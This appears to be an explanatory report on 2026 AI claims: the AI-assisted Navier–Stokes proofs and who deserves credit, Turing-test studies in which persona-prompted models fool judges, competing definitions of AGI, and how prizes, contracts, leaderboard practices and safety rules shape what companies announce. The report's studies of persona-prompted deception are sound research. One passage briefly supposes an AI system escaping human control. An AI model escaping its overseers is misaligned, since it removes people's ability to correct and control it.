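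*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) further complicates the description of the force as "contrived". It proves that, by some measures of distance, every smooth force has forces arbitrarily close to it that cause a blow-up. But the proof inserts a tiny copy of OpenAI's vortex into an ordinary flow, so the added force is as carefully designed as the original. The result fails under stricter measures of distance.

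Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, succeeded with a different construction. On 20 November they released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, written with heavy use of AI. According to Tao, the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then turn the approximation into an exact solution. The proof has a Lean version, but Tao thought the written paper still needed work to meet professional standards.

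For about ten weeks, it was accurate to say that AI had helped to settle the official problem but not the one most specialists cared about. Anyone who said in September that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" needed to mention the force. But calling it the "wrong problem" risked understating the result, because OpenAI had proved one of the four statements the institute had asked for, and nobody had proved any of them before.

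### Who deserves the credit?

Over several years, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of building a blow-up with a designed force, but their forces were not fully smooth. In August 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, using AI models from several companies, extended the method to smooth forces for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They published that result just before OpenAI's announcement, and Tao (2026) noted at the time that this was far earlier than they had planned.

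Buckmaster objected to how OpenAI came to work on the problem. He said that almost nobody else was pursuing smooth forces, and that OpenAI started only after learning of the pair's progress. He had also put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on them. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

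OpenAI agrees that it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and says it later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. It acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and points out that its own Euler proof is different because it uses no force.

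Both sides accept that news of the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort. That news alone was valuable, because knowing that a problem can be solved makes it worth spending millions of dollars on. It is much less clear whether OpenAI also learned the method from them. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. But they had already published their earlier work, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the similarity does not show that anyone used private drafts. OpenAI's prompts would show whether its staff suggested the approach, but not what was in the training data. The company says it offered to let the pair see the prompts.

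The result without a force raises fewer questions of this kind for Navier–Stokes, where Alpöge and Buckmaster were first. For the Euler equations, OpenAI was first, proving blow-up without a force in September. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released their own proof in November. Tao described it as human-readable and ranked it as the best digested of that day's three results.

Nobody has yet received the $1 million prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process, which includes a waiting period, was "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules cover assigning credit as well as judging a solution, so it may have to decide what share belongs to the people whose method came first.

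## Has a machine passed the Turing test or reached general intelligence?

Anyone who doubts that OpenAI solved the Clay Institute's problem can compare OpenAI's theorem with the written statement of the problem from 2000. The Turing test also has a written criterion, but people who announce that a machine has passed it often use an easier one. Artificial general intelligence has several criteria, and the same machine can meet some but not others. The two executives who announced its arrival in September 2026 did not choose among these criteria.

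### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and described a game instead. A man and a woman send typed answers to an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

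The pass mark therefore depends on how well people do. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so about as often. Later researchers mostly simplified the game to one person and one machine, with a judge who has to pick the person. Judges who could not tell the two apart would be wrong half the time, so 50% is the natural standard for this version.

The 30% pass mark comes from a forecast five sections later in the paper. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. He was forecasting progress and did not say that a machine this good would have passed. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about models that imitate particular people, draws the same distinction.

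Fooling interrogators 30% of the time is a low bar, because they are still right more than twice as often as they are wrong. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges talked for five minutes to a single hidden partner. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 22% of the time.

### Eugene Goostman and the ten judges

The best-known claim that a machine passed the Turing test rests on the 30% mark. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes the contest behind the claim, held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Thirty judges each played five games, one with each of five programs, for a total of 150 games. In each game, the judge typed to a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time, on two sides of a screen, with five minutes for both conversations together.

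Judges knew that one conversation partner was a person and the other a program, and afterwards they marked each as human, machine or "unsure". The program Eugene Goostman played 30 games, and in 10 of them the judge did not mark it as a machine. Reports said that Eugene had "convinced" ten judges, but some of them may only have been unsure, since Warwick and Shah counted any failure to identify the program correctly.

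They also treated Turing's forecast as a rule that a machine passes if judges fail to identify it more than 30% of the time. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify the program, or 33.3%. Nine would have been exactly 30%, so the milestone depended on one judge. The same program had fallen just short two years earlier with 29.17%, according to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014).

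A sample of 30 games is too small for such a fine distinction. One standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, 10/30, *n* is 30 and *z* is 1.96. The result is (0.397 ± 0.180) / 1.128, or about 19% to 51%. Eugene's true rate could have been well below 30%. A program that fooled 25% of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of 30 in about one test in five. The formula also treats the judges as a random sample, but the University of Reading (2014) listed a television actor and a member of the House of Lords among them.

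Eugene claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. When a judge asked how heavy it was, it replied that its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information about itself, and it called a question about breakfast "the third degree". Such replies would look evasive from an adult, but a judge could attribute them to youth or poor English. The organisers had also told the judges that some of the hidden people might be children. *Turing Test 2014* (2014), a blog post written days after the contest, argued that the persona had made the test easier. Turing's rules do not forbid such a persona, since he let players brag and mislead as much as they liked. But a program that only has to pass for a child writing in a second language needs to know much less than one that has to pass for an adult.

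Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that the organisers said Eugene had made history, and that a computing professor at the university was among the experts who disputed this. The sceptics were right, because Eugene's score met the organisers' threshold by the smallest possible margin, and that threshold was not Turing's criterion.

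### Jones and Bergen's three-player test

Language models soon did much better. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first tested them in a two-player game in which the judge talks to one partner, either a person or a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. In the 2024 experiment, the figure was 54%. Both scores were far above Turing's forecast, but judges recognised real people as human more often, about two-thirds of the time.

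In 2025 Jones and Bergen moved to a three-player game, which is closer to Turing's. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then decided which one was the person. Some models received only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

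| Length of chat | System | Persona | Share of games in which judges picked it as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o | No | 21% |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA | – | 23% |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 | Yes | 59% |
| 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
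| 15 minutes | ELIZA | – | 17% |

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the claim that "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" leaves out part of the system that passed. The researchers wrote the persona, knowing what kind of character might persuade a judge. Bergen said the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) objected in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that the conversations were too short, at about eight messages each, and that judges earned nothing extra for a correct answer. They added that only about three-quarters of the judges identified ELIZA as a machine, which suggests that many were not trying hard.

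But careless guessing cannot explain the high scores. If every attentive judge spots ELIZA and the rest pick at random, an error rate of 23% means that 46% of the choices were guesses. Random guesses pull every score towards 50%, which raises a bad imitator's score and lowers a very good one's. If the same share of judges guessed about GPT-4.5 without a persona, the attentive ones picked it as the human only about 24% of the time, rather than the overall 36%. With the persona, they picked it more than 73% of the time.

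Rahimov and colleagues make a better argument, that a score above 50% isn't evidence that the machine and the person were indistinguishable. A perfect imitator would score 50%, because judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so judges did notice a difference, but they took the machine's style for the human one. The result does meet Turing's test, which asked only whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with a human impostor, although neither Jones and Bergen nor the organisers in 2014 measured how often human impostors succeed.

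To see whether a stricter Turing test would change the outcome, Rahimov and colleagues ran a simple version and a stricter one. In the simple test, people had two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. In the stricter test, they had five minutes with a person and a machine together, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a 50-cent bonus for telling the two apart. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test but failed the stricter one. Because the researchers changed the length, format and pay together, it is unclear which change made the model fail.

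In an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues that had no time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. That model was older than GPT-4.5, so longer chats may not explain the result. Jones and Bergen tested the effect of length more directly by giving 205 new participants 15 minutes. The judges became somewhat better at spotting ELIZA, but still judged GPT-5, rather than the person, to be the human in 59% of games.

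Bergen does not think these results prove human-level intelligence. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he said the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Judges mostly made small talk and tended to trust partners who made typing errors or admitted not knowing something. Bergen contrasted these traits with the mathematics and logic he thinks Turing had in mind. Turing may have foreseen some of this, though. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and gets the sum wrong by 100.

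### A replication in Finnish

In May 2026 two Finnish researchers, Segersven and Henttonen, ran a test that they expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They reasoned that models see less Finnish than English during training, and that everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They registered their prediction in advance. They had the model write its own persona prompt from the instructions given to the human players, and added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the person's.

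There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model therefore met the registered condition for a pass, which was that the judges' accuracy would not differ significantly from chance. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human, at least for a newer model.

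The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study of only 36 games can easily miss a real difference. On the study's scale, 0 means judges performed at chance and 1 means every judge was right. The average score was 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about 68% of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen also recorded the judges' reasons. Judges who relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did best, though this evidence comes from only 24 judgements. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which ran a group version of the test with 17 people and 19 language models, also found that people sometimes mistook models for humans.

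Language models have passed the usual modern version of the Turing test when given a suitable persona and ordinary judges. Denying this because a stricter test might catch them understates what they have achieved. But a judge who knows how these models fail, and has a good reason to look for those failures, would be harder to fool, just as the attackers who found a weakness in the Go program KataGo were harder to beat than ordinary opponents.

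### What would count as AGI?

A conversation test measures only one of the many abilities that AGI is supposed to cover. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To check whether a system meets this definition, someone would have to compare it with workers across much of the economy. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, points out that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the job market could therefore make a system count as AGI, or stop it from counting, without any change in the system.

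The 2023 Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, with two levels above that. The tasks include learning new skills but not physical work. The paper placed the ChatGPT of that time in the lowest of these levels, "emerging AGI".

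*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It weights ten areas of ability equally, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, all drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. A system must score 100% to count as AGI, so one with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90% and not qualify. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored almost zero on storing new long-term memories.

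François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He gives less weight to what it can already do, because enough training or programming can produce skill at almost any particular task. Measuring intelligence this way requires accounting for how much knowledge and practice the system started with, which is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet.

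| Definition | Standard of comparison | What a system could lack and still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People doing paid work | Any ability that nobody pays for |
| DeepMind's levels | A percentile of skilled adults | Physical skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | A body, or any record of doing a job |
| Chollet | How quickly people learn | Much of an expert's knowledge |

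A system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. A model that did most office jobs better than people but forgot each job once it was finished might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would fail Hendrycks's. The ChatGPT of 2023 ranked at the lowest level of AGI on DeepMind's scale, although it clearly did not outperform people at most paid work, as the charter requires.

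### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quoted his guess that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In a separate interview he said that, for him, "we're there". A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

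As evidence, Brockman stressed how fast Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets on a user's computer, and he posted that ARC-AGI-3 was now saturated. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither he nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman's wording was also cautious enough to be almost unfalsifiable, because he described a feeling and a guess about what people would say later, whereas Huang's three words were a plain milestone claim. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

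The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's game, the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The society found evidence that Astra had some of the abilities these tests require, but nobody had tested it directly on others. It concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

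Astra's results were uneven. AGI Society lists OpenAI-reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AutomationBench score does not show that Astra is weaker than people on that test, because a percentage means little without a human baseline. The three scores together also do not show whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

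Days after the announcements, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. The society pointed out that the proof came from a different model, not Astra, so it supports the announcements less than it first appeared to. Brockman's claim was about "this model", and abilities spread across several systems do not add up to one general system. The evidence that Astra can pass Turing's game is also indirect, and the society lists it in its table only as "prior GPT evidence". Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Astra would probably do as well with a good persona, but that is a prediction.

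### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a better argument for AGI than either executive did. In Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were clumsy, but people could ask them about almost anything, including tasks nobody had trained them for. He argues that predicting text well requires broad knowledge of the world, so a machine that masters language also gains a broad ability. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here.

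On this view, critics who list things Astra can't do are asking for perfection rather than generality, since no single person can do everything that people can do. Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also answers the older objection that language models only repeat what they have seen.

The argument sets the bar for AGI too low. A system that will attempt any question but answers many of them badly is general in a sense, but it is hardly what OpenAI's charter describes or what most people expect when they read that AGI has arrived. The argument also doesn't support the claim that something special happened in September 2026, since by this standard systems had reached AGI years earlier.

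Agüera y Arcas would have reason to reconsider if the breadth of language models turned out to be an illusion, for instance if they kept failing, even with the right tools, at new kinds of task that people learn easily. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like evidence of that in the summer of 2026, but Astra's scores later weakened that evidence. It is harder to say what would persuade Brockman or Huang to reconsider, because neither named anything that Astra had to do.

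### The case that it has not

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This objection is strong because it rests on the meaning of "general". A system can score well on many tests and still have strange gaps in its abilities, and a system with such gaps cannot simply take over a person's job. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a near-zero score for long-term memory, a gap that would matter in most jobs.

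Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how the machines learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute him, because the test doesn't account for the huge amount of text the model had already learned from. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but they gained it from far less text. However, Bach's standard is far above human level, so a machine could fall short of it and still be AGI under all four definitions.

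Other sceptics overreach. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, said that Astra only did things for him that he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing an AI researcher's work faster sounds more like evidence for human-level ability than against it. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, because the term has no stable definition. That is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement, but without a definition, "Astra is not AGI" is no better supported than "AGI has arrived". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. This does not fit ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's settings contained no advice about the games.

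Walsh's objection is the easiest to test. Researchers could offer a prize for simple tasks that most eight-year-olds can do and a given model cannot. If a long public search found none, he would have to withdraw the objection. A model that learned as well as Astra from about as much text as a person reads in a lifetime would be strong evidence against Bach's objection. Goertzel would presumably want the machine to produce a good idea that he could not have had. Johnson would first need a definition that people had agreed on before the test, and evidence that the test measured it.

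### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the first bomb had worked, and its use soon changed the world. If AGI were a milestone of that kind, people would notice it without needing a definition.

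Their main argument is that nobody can tell on the day of release whether a system will have the effects that make AGI important, so people can apply the label only in retrospect. People care about AGI because they expect it to transform the economy or threaten human control, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's abilities are only loosely linked to its effects on the world. A capable model changes how an industry works only after companies reorganise and other inventions arrive, which takes years. They argue similarly that danger depends on how much power people give a system as well as on its abilities.

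Brockman's remarks fit this account surprisingly well, since he too expected people to settle the date in hindsight. The account also explains why the announcements of September 2026 led to little more than argument about a word.

Kapoor and Narayanan go too far, though, when they write that a declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. A contract can attach consequences to such a declaration, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did. More importantly, some abilities may have effects quickly. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders need to know before anyone misuses it, and they can't wait to see how the economy adapts. But this is a reason to test for specific dangerous abilities, which doesn't require deciding whether the model is AGI.

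If output jumped across many industries within months of a release, without the slow reorganisation they expect, that would be evidence against their view. A system that escaped human control through ability alone, after its operators had given it little power, would count against their argument about danger. If neither happens after systems have met even the strictest definitions, people who expected a sudden break would have to explain why it did not come.

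## How do prizes, contracts and safety rules affect what is claimed?

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026, neither named a test that could have proved him wrong. A simple model shows why a company might announce a milestone long before it is sure. Suppose the company gains *G* if the claim turns out to be true and loses *L* if it turns out to be false, while silence brings nothing. If *p* is the chance that the claim is true, announcing pays on average when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when:

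*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, if *G* is 10 and *L* is 1, the bar is 1/11, or about 9%. A company that was only 20% sure would announce and would be wrong four times out of five.

A rival close behind lowers the bar further. If the company would lose half a point by staying silent, because a competitor would take the headlines, the bar falls to (1 − 0.5)/11, or about 4.5%. Competition also discourages checking. Suppose the company could first find out whether the claim is true, but would lose the whole gain if a rival announced in the meantime. With no rival, it should always check. With a 10% chance of losing the race, it does better to announce unchecked if it is more than 50% sure the claim is true. With a 50% chance of losing, that threshold falls to about 17%.

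The consequences of a wrong claim vary widely. Kevin Weil's mistaken post about ten Erdős problems embarrassed OpenAI for a few days. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, although investors were probably also worried about Microsoft's competing products. Vague claims, such as the claim that the "AGI era" has begun, carry the least risk because nobody can disprove them.

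### What prizes reward

The Association for Computing Machinery awards the Gordon Bell Prize each year for advances in applying high-performance computing to science and engineering. IBM's cat-scale simulation won in 2009 because it ran a very large model efficiently on a very large machine. The judges did not have to decide whether the simulated cortex worked like a cat's. But the press release from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put "Cat-Size Cortex" and "Gordon Bell Prize Winner" in the same headline, and a reader could easily take the award as an endorsement of the biology. Henry Markram seems to have read it that way, since his letter to IBM called the award beyond belief.

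A prize can also change what people build. The Loebner Prize, which the businessman Hugh Loebner founded in 1990, held yearly Turing-test contests from 1991 to 2019. Nobody won the $100,000 gold medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but each year the entrant with the most humanlike program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, however poor the program was. In the first contest, each entrant chose a topic, and Joseph Weintraub won with PC Therapist, on the topic of "whimsical conversation". In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that this topic excused nonsensical replies. He compared the contest to a hypothetical Renaissance prize for human flight, which people would have tried to win by building better springs to jump with.

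The Loebner Prize's rules encouraged evasion because a program could beat the others with a few minutes of plausible chat. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy in the 2014 contest, had come second for the Loebner Prize several times.

The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize fix much more in advance. In 2024 the ARC Prize offered $600,000 to any team that scored 85% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its reasoning test. Entries had to run on a standard machine within a time limit and without internet access, and winners had to publish their code. The team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so it won nothing. A team that scored 53.5% took first place.

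That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a different hidden set, using far more computing power than the contest allowed. The foundation publicised the result as a breakthrough but did not pay out the $600,000. The contest was designed to measure what people could do cheaply with methods they were willing to publish, whereas OpenAI's run showed what a large company could do at great expense. Because the contest had fixed its conditions beforehand, nobody had to argue afterwards about which it was meant to reward.

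XTX Markets, a trading firm, created the AIMO Prize in 2023 and set aside $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their 2025 gold-medal systems private, so neither could qualify. In the smaller "progress" contests, entrants face new problems on fixed hardware and may build only on models that were public by a set date. Numina, a non-profit for open research on AI and mathematics, won the first with 29 correct answers out of 50, and a team from Nvidia won the second with 34.

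These rules encouraged cheap methods that others could repeat, but they also introduced distortions. The first AIMO contests required whole-number answers so that software could mark them, which meant a team could win without writing a proof. The 2025 ARC Prize winners generated many artificial puzzles to train their system, so part of their score reflects practice at that kind of puzzle. Openness rules also keep out some of the most capable systems, so anyone who took the 2024 contest scores as the limit of what AI could do would have badly underestimated it.

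### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also gain points by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck shifts each test score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, overstate the model's ability by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 4.6 points, even if the developer reports that score accurately. With 27 versions, the average overstatement is about 6 points.

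In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating. The site let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

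As a control, they also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points, with other companies' models ranked between them, so luck alone could change a model's rank. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top rating by roughly 100 points.

Private testing also gives a company data about what the site's users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly published weights together received about 30%. When the researchers added data from the site to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

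LMArena, the company that ran the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said its policy on private testing was public, any developer could use it, and companies that submitted more models were bound to have more tests. It also objected to the simulation, arguing that if variants really differ in quality, the best one wins partly because it is better, just as the most accurate shooter in a basketball league is not simply lucky. It pointed out that the related test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it did not measure human votes.

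The objection to the simulation is a good one, and 100 points is probably too high an estimate of luck. But the objection doesn't apply to the identical copies, which did not differ in quality. New votes on a released model can gradually correct a lucky start, but readers can't learn from them how many variants the company tried, or whether it picked the winner for accuracy or for charm.

Llama 4 showed how much the choice of variant could matter. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, which put its Maverick model in second place on LMArena, but it had earned that rating with an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Most of that drop can't be luck, because the two versions were different systems. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy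 as it expected, and changed the rules.

### What AGI was worth under contract

For several years, the definition of AGI affected how much OpenAI would owe its largest investor. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and under terms OpenAI later described, Microsoft's rights covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to keep such a powerful technology under non-profit control, but the clause also gave the company a way out of a commercial agreement.

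In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. This criterion is easier to check than the comparison with human workers in OpenAI's charter, but it has little to do with how general a system is. A program that was very good at trading shares but could do nothing else might meet it, and a system that could do every human job would not if it earned little.

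| Agreement | Who would decide | What a finding of AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, with a profit test | The same, once the profit test was met |
| October 2025 | An independent panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose access to confidential research methods |
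| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have disclosed |

The 2025 agreement removed much of the clause's force because it let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies weakened the clause further by agreeing that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress.

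While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had one to deny it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, may have been right when he said in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves, but his company stood to lose from such a claim.

The clause is poor evidence that OpenAI's talk of AGI was a contractual manoeuvre. OpenAI never formally declared AGI in the years when doing so would have released it from obligations to Microsoft. Brockman said "we're there" about five months after the clause had stopped affecting OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Other contracts may still have influenced what OpenAI said. The Information reported in early 2026 that part of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. But OpenAI has less need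 to argue about the definition of AGI if it can meet that condition by going public.

### Do bold claims help to raise money?

Financial incentives sometimes clearly affect what companies claim about AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing most of the work by hand. Prosecutors allege a plain falsehood about what the software had done, and they had internal records to check the claim against.

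The evidence about leading AI companies is more circumstantial. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it added to its prospectus that it might soon reach a threshold for AI speeding up its own research. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentioned the suspicion that the addition was promotion as well as disclosure, since a company about to sell shares has reason to hint that its models will soon improve themselves.

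In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found some support for this in the original filing. He wrote that self-improving AI was the core of the business plan and that the company had played down the dangers considerably. If he is right, the filing described the same ability to investors mainly as a reason to buy.

But Anthropic put the new passage among the risk factors, where companies list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It admitted there that it had noticed large increases in its research speed only after they had happened. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer this. Investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus, so *L* is much higher than it is for an embarrassing post.

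A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Researchers could test whether fundraising changes what companies announce by comparing the claims companies make shortly before raising money with those they make at other times. This is difficult for the largest developers, which have raised money so often that there are few periods without fundraising to compare.

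### When a company gains by claiming less

Safety rules can reverse the incentive. If a rule imposes duties on a company once its models reach some dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to announce that milestone. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the company loses 5 points by taking on the duties and 20 if it stays silent and is caught. It does better by staying silent as long as the chance of being caught is below 5/20, or 25%. Outside inspection raises that chance, as does California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that forbids large AI developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

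Anthropic wrote its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it decides for itself whether it has crossed the thresholds in them. Under the 2025 version, if AI dramatically accelerated the company's research, Anthropic had to protect its models much more strongly against theft. The company has since revised the policy, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, include an "updated threshold" for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the non-profit METR, explained the new criterion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. According to Cotra (2026), it has two parts:

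- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work.
- The cause could plausibly be AI, and not simply more computing power or other inputs.

METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

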